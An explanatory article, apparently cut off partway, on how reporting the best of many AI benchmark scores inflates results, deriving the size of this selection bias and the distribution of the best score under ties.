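# Confidence intervals for the best of many evaluation scores

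## What does a reported best score estimate?

Developers of AI systems often test several versions of a system on the same set of questions, keep the version with the highest score and report that score. The usual confidence interval, or error bar, doesn't account for the other versions they tried. The highest of several noisy scores is likely to have been raised by luck, so the reported score is too high on average, and an interval centred on it is too high as well. Statisticians call this overestimate selection bias, or the winner's curse.

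A best score may estimate any of three quantities, and a correction that suits one can be wrong for another. Anyone correcting the excess therefore has to specify first which quantity the score is meant to estimate.

### Items, scores and error bars

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for grading the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 reported software problems that an AI agent has to fix, and automated tests check each fix. Few people care about those 500 problems for their own sake, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items.

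A configuration is one complete version of the system being tested: a model or checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), a prompt template (the fixed wording around each item), a scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps) and all the settings. Its true score is the average it would get over the whole population of items, and its observed score is its average over the items in the test.

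Not every evaluator wants to estimate the population average. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which concerns a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns a broader population of similar questions, as ExecutiveGov reported. NIST notes that evaluators who compute a plain average may not make clear which one they want. The choice matters when they select the highest-scoring configuration. If only the fixed questions count and every configuration gives the same answers each time, the highest observed score is the highest benchmark accuracy, and luck has not inflated it. Selection bias arises when the questions stand in for a broader population or when the answers vary from run to run.

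The results of testing several configurations form a score matrix, with one row per item and one column per configuration. In the simplest case each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The average of a column, x̄, is that configuration's observed score, and with n items its standard error is

SE = √( x̄(1 − x̄) / n ).

If a configuration solves 70% of 1,000 items, its score has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. The naive interval is the ordinary interval computed for the winner, the configuration with the highest observed score, while ignoring the other configurations' scores.

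The formula assumes that items are independent draws. When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, it can give a standard error that is far too small. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found that the standard error accounting for grouping was about three times the simple one.

A confidence interval is judged by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the quantity it estimates. A 95% interval should contain the true score in about 95 of every 100 fresh draws of the benchmark. On small benchmarks, the ordinary interval has lower coverage than this even without selection. In simulations with 100 items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that it covered the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends other formulas for small benchmarks, such as the Wilson score interval. For the best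 of many scores on a small benchmark, selection therefore adds error to an interval that is already somewhat too short.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in an observed score into data noise, which comes from the particular items in the benchmark, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same item differently on different occasions. The two variances add up to the total. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. In an example from Miller, where answers are graded right or wrong and the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated runs can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

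The columns of a score matrix also tend to err together. All the configurations face the same items, and an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the others, so a lucky draw of easy items lifts every column. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two columns A and B as

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B ),

where ρ is the correlation between their item-by-item scores. The higher the correlation, the more exactly a shared benchmark can tell two configurations apart. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 items, and a model that solves about half of them, Wang puts the standard error of a difference at 6 points without the pairing and 4 points with it. Averaging repeated answers as well brings it down to 1 or 2.

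Only noise that the columns do not share can make the wrong configuration score highest or inflate the maximum on average. Noise that all columns share cannot change which configuration scores highest, and it raises the top score as often as it lowers it.

### Three quantities behind one number

Suppose a team tries two prompt templates on a benchmark of 1,000 items and reports the higher score. The true scores, which the team does not know, are 70% and 69%, and the correlation between the columns is 0.6. By the formula above, the difference between the observed scores has a standard deviation of 1.30 points, which is larger than the true gap of 1 point.

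A reported best score may be meant to estimate the highest true score among the configurations tried, whichever configuration has it. Here the best prompt in the known set has a true score of 70%, regardless of the benchmark results. People who want to know how capable a model is, rather than how well a particular prompt suits it, want something like this highest true score. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that a single static prompt measures a model under one way of calling it and does not fully characterise its capability. For estimating the highest true score, it matters little whether the benchmark has identified the best prompt.

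A team about to put the winner into a product cares very much about the winner's true score, because that is the performance its users will get. That score is 70% if the team happened to pick the better template and 69% if it did not. This target is unusual because it depends on the data. With another sample of 1,000 items, the other template might win, and its true score is different. Coverage still makes sense, but both the interval and the value it has to contain now vary from sample to sample.

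The remaining candidate belongs to the search, not to any one configuration. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, contrast a retrospective question, which candidate looked best on the sample used for searching, with an operational one: if someone reran the same tuning rule on a new sample and used whatever it returned on fresh data, what performance should they expect? Formally, let D be the items that the tuner uses, â(D) the configuration it returns, and μ(w, a) the average score of configuration a on item w. The target is

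θ = E[ μ(W, â(D)) ],

where W is a new item independent of D, and the average runs over new items, over possible samples D and over the tuner's own randomness. Zhang and colleagues define one such value for each tuning budget. A company that retunes its prompts for every new model needs this number, and so does anyone comparing two automatic prompt optimisers, because neither has a lasting interest in the particular prompt that won last time. With a fixed menu, θ is simply the winner's true score averaged over repeated benchmarks. It can never exceed the highest true score, and it falls short whenever the search sometimes picks wrongly.

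When a single configuration is fixed in advance, all three quantities are equal. This may be why evaluation reports so rarely specify which one the score estimates.

### How the two errors fit together

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, worked out how these targets relate in the setting of randomised experiments, where a firm tests several treatments and adopts the best performer. They measure the winner's observed score against two yardsticks, the winner's own true score and the highest true score, and they bring in regret, a term from decision theory for what the decision-maker loses by not having chosen the truly best option. The three satisfy an identity:

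(observed − winner's true score) − (observed − highest true score) = highest true score − winner's true score = regret.

The identity holds in every sample, and therefore on average, because the observed score cancels. It applies to benchmarks with shared items as well as to experiments.

In the example of the two templates, suppose the scores are roughly normal and equally noisy. The weaker template is 1 point worse on average, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.30 points, so the weaker template scores higher on 22.1% of benchmarks. The team loses 1 point each time it deploys the weaker template, so the average regret is 0.221 points.

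The reported score exceeds the highest true score by an average of 0.165 points. The stronger template's measured score equals its true score on average, and the reported score differs from it only when the weaker template scores higher. This happens on 22.1% of benchmarks, where the weaker template leads by an average of 0.75 points.

The error against the winner's own true score is larger. When the stronger template wins, its observed score exceeds its true score by 0.25 points on average, since it is a little more likely to win on a day when it was lucky. When the weaker one wins it has usually needed a good deal of luck, and its observed score is 0.87 points too high on average. Weighted by how often each happens, that makes 0.386 points, and

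0.386 − 0.165 = 0.221.

So the team will report 70.17% on average. The better of its two templates has a true score of 70%, and the template it deploys after testing both has a true score of 69.78% on average.

These differences are small because there are only two templates, but they show why no single correction works for both targets. Regret is never negative, so the reported score always overshoots the winner's true score by at least as much as it overshoots the highest true score. Subtracting 0.386 points gives an estimate that is right on average for a team deploying the winner, but 0.221 points too low for the best template's true score. Subtracting 0.165 points gives an estimate that is right on average for the best template, but 0.221 points too high for the winner. Berman and colleagues found no method that did best on every target in their simulations, and they conclude that the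 correction has to suit the decision.

One of their pairings of decisions with targets is debatable. They pair the highest true score with a firm that tests challengers against an established default and wants to be confident of an improvement before it switches. But such a firm will switch to the challenger that won, so its gain is that challenger's true score minus the default's. The winner's true score therefore seems the better target for an AI developer deciding whether to replace a prompt already in use. A developer who only has to choose a configuration, and doesn't need to estimate its score, can ignore both errors, because regret depends on which configuration wins and not on its reported score.

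### Where best-of-many numbers come from

A reported best score is often the highest across several prompt templates. Aali and colleagues scored six models under five prompting methods on seven benchmarks, and their summary table reports each model's highest score minus its baseline. For OpenAI's o3 Mini, the five averages were 70.9%, 73.2%, 72.7%, 73.1% and 73.1%, each with an ordinary 95% interval of a little over 3 points either way. The reported gain of 2.3 points is the difference between the 73.2% and the 70.9% baseline. The top score is only 0.1 points above two others, and any of the top four might well have come first on another sample of items. The study's prompt optimisers did not use the test items, so the only selection on those items is the final choice among the five methods. Prompt effects can also be hard to distinguish from noise. When the research organisation Epoch AI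 varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Training runs offer many more scores to choose from. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, tested each training method every 20 steps and reported its score at the best checkpoint, using the same benchmarks to choose the checkpoint and to report the results. A run of 680 steps gives 34 checkpoints to choose from. Every method was scored this way, so the selection probably distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts the absolute scores. An appendix gives the results under two other selection rules. *Where Groups Split* (2026) chooses from fewer checkpoints, defining "best accuracy" as the maximum over the last five.

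Picking the best score can inflate it substantially when the test is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning work, describes choosing checkpoints on about 36 questions, where the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Two peak scores of 66.7% and 41.7% fell to 55.6% and 35.0% on a 500-sample test, although the version ranked best stayed best. Choosing checkpoints on separate data avoids this bias in the test score. *AIPO* (2026) picked each checkpoint on a validation split taken from the training data and only then scored it on the test sets. Most evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 avoid the choice altogether, because they use the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise.

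Selection among scaffolds often happens on the leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which covers a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, charts every submitted run but lists only the best combination of agent and model for each model version. The gaps between scaffolds are often too wide for luck to have much effect on which one wins. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified shifted GPT-5 by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Other gaps are smaller. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% with one scaffold and 66.1% with another, each plus or minus 2.7. Developers select in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a "highest single-agent" score on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp. When Anthropic later found nine illegitimate solutions and lowered that score from 74.72% to 74.01%,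 it re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration.

Finally, a developer can run the same configuration several times and keep the best run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this would raise a score. They ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs, and the gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. The model DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4%, and its best run reached 37.0%. (The best run is not the same as "pass@5", which counts an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds and was 52.9% for the same agent.) All ten runs of a configuration have the same true score, so no choice among them can be wrong, regret is zero, and the three quantities coincide. The 2.6 points by which the best run beat the average are therefore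 luck, whichever of the three the score is meant to estimate.

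## How much does picking the best inflate the score?

The average excess in a best score depends on how many configurations a developer tried, how many items the benchmark has, how often the configurations disagree about an item, and how far apart their true scores are. A short formula gives this average when the true scores are all equal. Gaps between the true scores can only reduce the excess.

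### Why the error is upward on average

Suppose K configurations have true scores μ₁, …, μ_K and observed scores x̄₁, …, x̄_K. Each observed score equals its true score on average. The highest observed score is different. Let configuration 1 have the highest true score. In any sample the highest observed score is at least x̄₁, because x̄₁ is one of the candidates, so its average is at least μ₁:

E[ max(x̄₁, …, x̄_K) ] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μ_K).

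The expected value of the highest score is at least the highest expected score, by Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. The two are equal only if the best configuration scores highest in every sample. Berman and colleagues derive the bias for two treatments in the same way. The argument doesn't require normal noise or independent columns, but it doesn't give the size of the bias.

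The inflation depends only on the noise that the columns don't share. Adding a constant to every score raises the maximum by exactly that constant, as de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña note in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), so shared noise averages out.

### The formula for tied configurations

Suppose all K true scores equal p, and every pair of columns has the same correlation ρ, which is not negative. With right-or-wrong grading, the variance of a single item's score is σ² = p(1 − p). If the scores are roughly normal, each one splits into three parts:

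x̄_k = p + S + e_k.

Here S is the noise common to all columns, with variance ρσ²/n, and e_k is the configuration's own noise, with variance (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The own-noise terms are independent of each other. The highest score is p + S + max(e_k), and S averages zero, so

bias = E[M_K] · σ√( (1 − ρ)/n ),

where M_K is the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

A count of disagreements can replace the correlation. On any item, two configurations' scores differ by 1 if the configurations disagree and by 0 if they agree. With equal true scores, the variance of that difference is simply d, the share of items on which the two disagree. The same variance is also 2σ²(1 − ρ). Setting the two expressions equal gives σ²(1 − ρ) = d/2, and so

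bias = E[M_K] · √( d/(2n) ).

Anyone who has the score matrix can count d directly. For *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues tested 15 open models on the question set MMLU with 100 prompt templates each, and they released the resulting score matrices.

The remaining factor, E[M_K], depends only on the number of configurations. It is the integral

E[M_K] = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx,

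a special case of the formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for any rank. In it φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below x: one of the K draws lands at x and the other K − 1 fall below it. For a quick calculation, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 1.87 for K = 20.

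Suppose a team tries 20 prompt templates on 500 items. Every template has a true score of 70%, and any two disagree on 42 items, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. The share of disagreements, d, is 0.084, so √(d/(2n)) is 0.92 points and the bias is 1.87 × 0.92, or about 1.7 points. The best score the team reports will therefore be 71.7% on average. If the templates' results were independent, two templates would disagree on 210 items, and the bias would be 1.87 times each score's standard error of 2.05 points, or 3.8 points.

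| Templates tried (K) | E[M_K] | Bias with 42 disagreements (points) | Bias with independent columns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 3.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.71 | 3.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 5.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.97 | 6.64 |

The inflation grows quickly over the first few templates and more slowly after that. Trying ten templates instead of one adds 1.4 points, and trying a thousand instead of ten adds only another 1.6. A reader who knows only roughly how many configurations a developer tried can therefore still make a fair guess at the bias, but not if the developer tested variants privately and the reader thinks K was 1.

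The number of items has a stronger effect. Four times as many items halve the bias, so on 2,000 items the 20 templates would inflate the best score by 0.86 points. When configurations are tied, the winner's lucky surplus of correct answers keeps growing as items are added, but the surplus divided by the number of items shrinks. In the example, the surplus averages 8.6 correct answers by the 500th item, and 78% of it accumulates after the 25th. It is therefore a little misleading for benchmarks, though true, to call selection bias mainly a small-sample phenomenon, as De la Pena and colleagues do. Their reason is that, with tied configurations and normal noise, the 26th item adds only a tenth as much to the surplus as the first.

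### Unequal disagreement and a general ceiling

In a real pool some pairs of templates are near copies and others are not, so no single d describes them all. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for tied leaders with any pattern of correlation, the bias is still approximately a constant divided by √n. The constant is the expected maximum of normal variables with the same covariances as the item scores. The paper's estimates of the bias for the leaders of 14 public benchmarks range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Computing the constant takes a simulation, but limits on it can be calculated by hand using the Sudakov–Fernique inequality.

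*An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality* (Chatterjee, 2008) gives a short proof of a version that allows true scores to differ within a pool. If two pools of normally distributed scores have the same true scores, and the mean squared difference between every pair in pool X is no larger than that between the matching pair in pool Y, then the expected maximum of X is no larger than that of Y. So if each pair of the 20 templates disagrees on between 32 and 52 items, the bias must lie between the formula's values for 32 and 52 items, which are 1.5 and 1.9 points.

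Someone who knows nothing about the disagreements can still use a ceiling:

bias ≤ σ√( 2 log(K)/n ),

with the natural logarithm. The proof that de la Pena and colleagues give replaces the maximum with a smooth function that is never smaller. For any θ > 0, the largest noise term is at most (1/θ) log Σ exp(θ e_k), where e_k now stands for the whole noise in column k. Taking the average, and moving it inside the logarithm by Jensen's inequality, leaves a sum of K terms, each no larger than exp(θ²σ²/(2n)). The bias is therefore at most log(K)/θ + θσ²/(2n), and the choice θ = √(2n log K)/σ makes this as small as possible.

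They state the theorem with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix in place of σ². In the running example that eigenvalue is 16.2 times σ², which would make the ceiling four times higher for no good reason. The proof itself needs only the variance of the noisiest column. (Right-or-wrong scores are not exactly normal, and setting σ to ½ makes the bound strictly valid for them.)

The ceiling for the 20 templates is 5.0 points, almost three times the actual bias. It is useful for showing that a 10-point lead cannot be due to selection alone, but it is a poor estimate of the bias because it doesn't use the correlation.

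### When one configuration really is better

Picking the best inflates the score most when all configurations have the same true score. If every weaker configuration's true score rose to match the best one's and the noise stayed the same, no observed score would fall, so the maximum wouldn't fall and its bias relative to the highest true score could not shrink. The bias relative to the winner's own true score is also largest at a tie, because the winner's noise is never larger than the largest noise in the pool, and at a tie the two are equal.

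With two configurations, the effect of a gap has an exact formula. Let A be better than B by a true gap g, and let a be the standard deviation of the difference between their observed scores. The higher score is A + max(B − A, 0). Since A is right on average, the bias against the highest true score is the average of the second term:

bias = a[ φ(α) − αΦ(−α) ], with α = g/a.

The result comes from Clark (1961), as *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) notes. It is also used for maxima of other noisy quantities. For example, *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies it to uncertain elevation maps. The regret is gΦ(−α), the gap times the probability that B wins. Adding the regret to the bias gives aφ(α), the average excess of the winner's observed score over its true score.

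For two templates that disagree on 42 of 500 items, a is 1.30 points. If their true scores are tied, both biases are 0.52 points. With a gap of 1 point, similar to the earlier two-template example, the bias is about 0.16 points against the highest true score and 0.38 against the winner's own. With a gap of 2 points, the biases are 0.03 and 0.16, in the same order. A larger benchmark also reduces the bias by a far larger factor when there is a gap. Quadrupling the number of items halves the bias at a tie, but with a 1-point gap it cuts the bias against the highest true score to about a tenth.

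This reassurance does not carry over to a large pool. Suppose one of the 20 templates has a true score of 70% and the other 19 have 69%, with the same noise as before. The best template wins only about a quarter of the time, because each of the other 19 has a chance to beat it by luck. Numerical integration gives a bias of 0.85 points relative to the highest true score, half of what it was when all the true scores were equal. Relative to the winner's own true score, the bias is still 1.6 points, barely less than the original 1.7. The gap therefore makes almost no difference to a team that deploys its winner, since that winner is usually a 69% template that needed luck to come first.

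### Reruns of one configuration

If a developer runs a single configuration K times and keeps the best run, the columns differ only because of prediction noise. The standard deviation of the score between runs on the same items is then √(d/(2n)), and the bias is E[M_K] times that. For the best of ten runs, the bias is 1.54 standard deviations.

The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues can be used to check the formula. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so the formula predicts that the best of ten runs will exceed the average by 2.3 points. The actual excess was 2.6. For the same model in nano-agent, a simpler scaffold, the formula predicts 1.5 points and the actual excess was 1.0. Differences of this size are expected because the maximum of a single set of runs varies by chance. Averaged over nine of the twelve combinations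 of model, scaffold and temperature, the predicted excess is 2.05 points and the actual excess is 1.96. The standard deviation and the best run come from the same ten runs, so the agreement mainly confirms that run-to-run noise is close to normal.

Two identical runs of one of these agents also differ more often than two templates in the running example do. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items implies that two runs of DeepSWE-preview give different results on about 112 items. This fits Wang's finding, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, that the variance of the item-by-item difference is close to p(1 − p), which makes d close to p(1 − p) as well. At DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4%, this rule gives 113 items. The rule is less accurate for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which averaged 63.5%. It predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the measured one was 1.1.

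At a true score of 70%, Wang's rule gives 105 disagreements on 500 items, compared with 42 in the running example, and the bias for the best of 20 rises from 1.7 to 2.7 points. So the configurations in the running example are more alike than a typical pair of models. The example suits small wording changes on a model with little randomness, but it understates the bias for agents that take a different path each time.

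*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting the best run after inspecting the results. The average of the runs doesn't have this selection bias and is less noisy than any single run.

### How many independent candidates is a pool worth?

Picking the best inflates the score less when the configurations are similar, because their errors are correlated. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent columns, each with the full standard error, that would produce the same bias. In the running example, the bias with 20 templates is 0.84 standard errors. Three independent columns would give 0.85, so the effective number is about three. With the same correlation, it would be nearly five for 100 templates and between eight and nine for 1,000.

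Machine learning researchers have long observed this kind of similarity. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. By the formula for ties, reducing disagreement from 38% to 15% lowers the bias by more than a third. Even if all 66 classifiers had been tied, the best score would have been only about 0.3 points too high, because the test set has 50,000 images.

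*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, measured the bias for prompt selection on much smaller tests. It used four score matrices from two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three text-classification tasks. It resampled these matrices to simulate a developer who tries between 1 and 100 prompts on 20 to 200 items and reports the winner's score. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of items, as the formula predicts. It reached 8.8 points on the Subj task with 100 prompts and 100 items. The study estimated that its pools of 105 to 111 candidates behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws.

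Positive correlation reduces the selection bias, because it leaves less noise of its own in each column and only that noise contributes to the bias. The preprint is therefore wrong to describe it as a reason why real pools "inflate this bias beyond the independent-candidates textbook case". The Sudakov–Fernique inequality covers pools with unequal correlations and unequal true scores. If no pair of columns is negatively correlated, the expected maximum is no higher than for independent columns with the same true scores and standard errors. Negative correlation can increase the bias, but only slightly in a large, evenly correlated pool. With 100 columns, the correlation shared by every pair cannot be below −1/99, and at that limit the bias is only half a percent larger than under independence.

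The preprint compares the winner's score with the winner's own accuracy on fresh data, so the excess also includes regret, the gap between the best true score and the winner's. Positive correlation still reduces the average excess when it is equal across all pairs. If s is the standard deviation of the noise that each score doesn't share with the others, and f(s) is the expected maximum score, then the average excess is s·f′(s). This product grows with s because f is convex, and positive correlation makes s smaller.

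The study's other results agree with the derivation but not with its wording. A pool equivalent to 3.5 draws is less exposed to luck than one equivalent to 105. The 8.8-point bias is also smaller than 100 independent, equally accurate prompts would produce on 100 items, for any true score between about 14% and 86%.

The effective numbers also look too low to explain the measured bias of 8.8 points. On 100 items a right-or-wrong score can't have a standard error above 5 points, so four independent draws would inflate the best score by at most 5.1 points. A bias of 8.8 points requires at least 16 draws. The discrepancy may come from how the study counts. One of its two estimators is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variance is distributed over independent directions. Noise shared by all candidates dominates that ratio but doesn't affect which one is picked. For the 20 templates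 in the running example the ratio is 1.5, half the number of independent draws that would produce the same bias. A pool of about 108 candidates with a ratio of 3.5 would have a correlation near 0.53 if all pairs were alike, and the formula then gives a bias of up to 8.6 points for the best of 100, close to the measured 8.8. The second estimator works backwards from the observed selection gap, and the preprint reports that it agrees with the first. Such a low count from that method is much harder to reconcile with the measured bias.

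The same caution applies to the study's most surprising finding, that prompts written by a language model add far less diversity than handwritten or paraphrased ones. The effective number per candidate was 0.017 to 0.041 for the model-written prompts and 0.14 to 0.24 for the other kinds. But this ratio falls as a group grows, even if its members stay equally similar. If every pair of candidates has a correlation of 0.8, the participation ratio per candidate is 0.15 in a group of 10 and 0.016 in a group of 100. If the model-written group was much larger than the others, its size alone could explain most of the difference.

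The study's warning about corrections is better supported. It compared six ways of reporting the winner's score, and a correction based on the full number of candidates overshot so much that leaving the score alone was better. In the running example, subtracting the 5.0-point ceiling from a score that is 1.7 points too high leaves it 3.3 points too low. In the study, a correction based on the effective number of candidates had a mean squared error no higher than any other method's.

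The preprint also covers how to divide a fixed number of model calls between more prompts and more items. On tasks where accuracy was already near its maximum, it was best to use almost all of the calls on more items. Where prompts could still improve the score substantially, trying more of them continued to help, even though each new prompt added little that was independent of the rest.

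## How does the best score vary when several configurations tie?

A confidence interval depends on the whole distribution of the best observed score, including how often it lands far above or far below the highest true score, so knowing the average excess is not enough. For a single configuration, the central limit theorem gives the distribution. The delta method, the usual way to extend the theorem to other quantities, fails for the best of several scores when configurations tie for the highest true score. A more general version of the method still works and can be used to calculate how often the naive interval misses the highest true score.

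### Why the ordinary delta method fails at a tie

Suppose K configurations have true scores μ = (μ₁, …, μ_K) and observed scores x̄ = (x̄₁, …, x̄_K) on n items. When n is large, the scaled errors √n(x̄ − μ) are approximately jointly normal by the central limit theorem. Let Z = (Z₁, …, Z_K) be a draw from that normal distribution. Each Z_k has mean zero and the standard deviation of configuration k's score on a single item. The correlation between Z_j and Z_k equals the correlation between configurations j and k's scores on the same item.

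The delta method extends this result to any smooth function f of the scores. It approximates f near the true scores by its tangent, so f(x̄) − f(μ) is roughly a weighted sum of the errors x̄_k − μ_k. A weighted sum of jointly normal errors is normal, and its standard deviation is easy to calculate. But this works only if the tangent exists, which means that reversing a small change in the scores must reverse the change in f.

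The maximum of two scores has a tangent as long as the scores differ. If template A has a true score of 70% and template B has 69%, a small change in A's score moves the maximum by the same amount, and a small change in B's has no effect. The limit is then just A's own normal distribution. Now suppose both are at 70%. Raising A by 0.1 points raises the maximum to 70.1%, but lowering A by 0.1 points leaves it at 70%, because B is still there. The formula

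max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

shows where the trouble comes from. The absolute value has a sharp corner, or kink, at a = b, and no straight line approximates it on both sides.

### The derivative of the maximum

Even at the kink, the maximum changes at a definite rate in any single direction. Let h = (h₁, …, h_K) be a direction, meaning a list of how fast each score moves. A function φ is Hadamard directionally differentiable at μ if there is a continuous function φ′_μ such that

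[ φ(μ + tₙhₙ) − φ(μ) ] / tₙ → φ′_μ(h)

for every sequence of step sizes tₙ that shrinks to zero from above and every sequence of directions hₙ that approaches h. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, compare this definition with ordinary Hadamard differentiability, which also allows negative steps and requires φ′_μ to be linear. They show that linearity is the only real difference: a directionally differentiable function whose derivative happens to be linear is differentiable in the ordinary sense too.

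The definition lets the direction vary because the observed scores are μ + tₙhₙ, with tₙ = 1/√n and hₙ = √n(x̄ − μ), and the direction of the sampling error, hₙ, is different for every sample. Cárcamo, Cuevas and Rodríguez (2019) point out in *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals* that a definition with a fixed direction is too weak for the delta method in general. For the maximum, though, the two definitions agree, because changing the scores never moves the maximum by more than the largest change in any one score.

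Let m be the highest true score and let T be the tied set, the configurations whose true score is exactly m. The directional derivative of the maximum is the largest nudge among the tied leaders:

φ′_μ(h) = max over k in T of h_k.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the best configuration outside T is a gap g below m. The directions hₙ converge, so there is some number B that none of their entries exceeds in size. After a step of size tₙ, every leader has a score of at least m − tₙB, while every other configuration has at most m − g + tₙB. Once 2tₙB is smaller than g, no configuration outside T can be highest, and the maximum is exactly m + tₙ · max over T of hₙ,ₖ. Subtracting m and dividing by tₙ leaves the largest entry of hₙ over the tied set, which converges to the largest entry of h. (If every configuration is tied, the step about the gap is unnecessary.)

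The derivative of the best score is the largest change in score among the configurations tied for the lead. It is linear in those changes only when there is a single leader, because it then equals that leader's own change.

### The limit law

The directional delta method keeps the conclusion of the ordinary one and drops the requirement of linearity. If √n(x̄ − μ) converges in distribution to Z, and φ is Hadamard directionally differentiable at μ, then √n(φ(x̄) − φ(μ)) converges in distribution to φ′_μ(Z). Fang and Santos credit the theorem to Alexander Shapiro, in 1991, and Lutz Dümbgen, in 1993, who proved it independently. Applied to the best score, it gives

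√n( max x̄_k − max μ_k ) → max over k in T of Z_k.

When several configurations tie for the best true score, the error of the best observed score behaves like the largest of a set of correlated normal errors, one for each tied configuration. The other configurations have no influence in the limit of large samples.

For a finite set of configurations, there is little need for the general theorem. With enough items, the winner almost certainly comes from the tied set. Whenever it does, the scaled error of the best score is exactly the largest scaled error among the tied configurations, and its limiting distribution follows from the central limit theorem. Berman and colleagues derive the case of two treatments, where the limit at a tie is the maximum of two normals.

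The theorem is useful because it also covers other functions with kinks. The main example in Dümbgen (1993), *On nondifferentiable functions and the bootstrap*, is the list of eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which is differentiable only where all the eigenvalues differ. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) applies the theorem to bounds on the probability that one event caused another. Each bound is the largest or smallest of several expressions, and when two or more expressions tie for it, the limiting distribution is again that of a maximum or minimum of correlated normals.

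The error of the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the error of a single average does, even when several configurations tie. Statisticians call this the parametric rate. Some estimates, such as those of a whole unknown curve, can converge more slowly. A tie does change the shape and centre of the limiting distribution of the error multiplied by √n. This distribution is normal and centred on zero when there is a single leader, but with several leaders it is usually lopsided, and its mean is above zero unless their errors are identical.

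In the running example, with 20 tied templates, 500 items and a correlation of 0.8, the limit has a mean of 0.84 standard errors of a single score, which is the 1.7-point bias from the earlier formula. Its standard deviation is 0.92 in the same units, slightly less than that of a single score. The best score exceeds the highest true score on about 82% of benchmarks.

In the limit law, "tied" means exactly equal. If one template has a true score of 70% and the other 19 have true scores of 69%, the tied set contains only the first template and the limit is normal. But 500 items are far too few for the limit to apply, since the best template gets the highest observed score only about a quarter of the time. At 10,000 items, the chance that any of the other 19 scores higher is at most about half a percent.

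Dümbgen's version of the theorem also describes these near-ties. It lets the true scores depend on n, so that configuration k is Δ_k/√n away from a common value. The scaled error of the best score then converges to

max(Z_k + Δ_k) − max(Δ_k),

where both maxima run over the configurations that approach the common value. When all the Δ's are zero, this is the limit for an exact tie. When one configuration is far ahead of the rest, it is close to that configuration's own error. Near-ties lie in between, and the distribution changes gradually as the gap grows relative to the noise.

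### How often the naive interval misses

The naive interval contains the highest true score when the best observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of that true score. When the configurations tie exactly, the winner's true score equals the highest true score, so the interval's coverage is the same for both.

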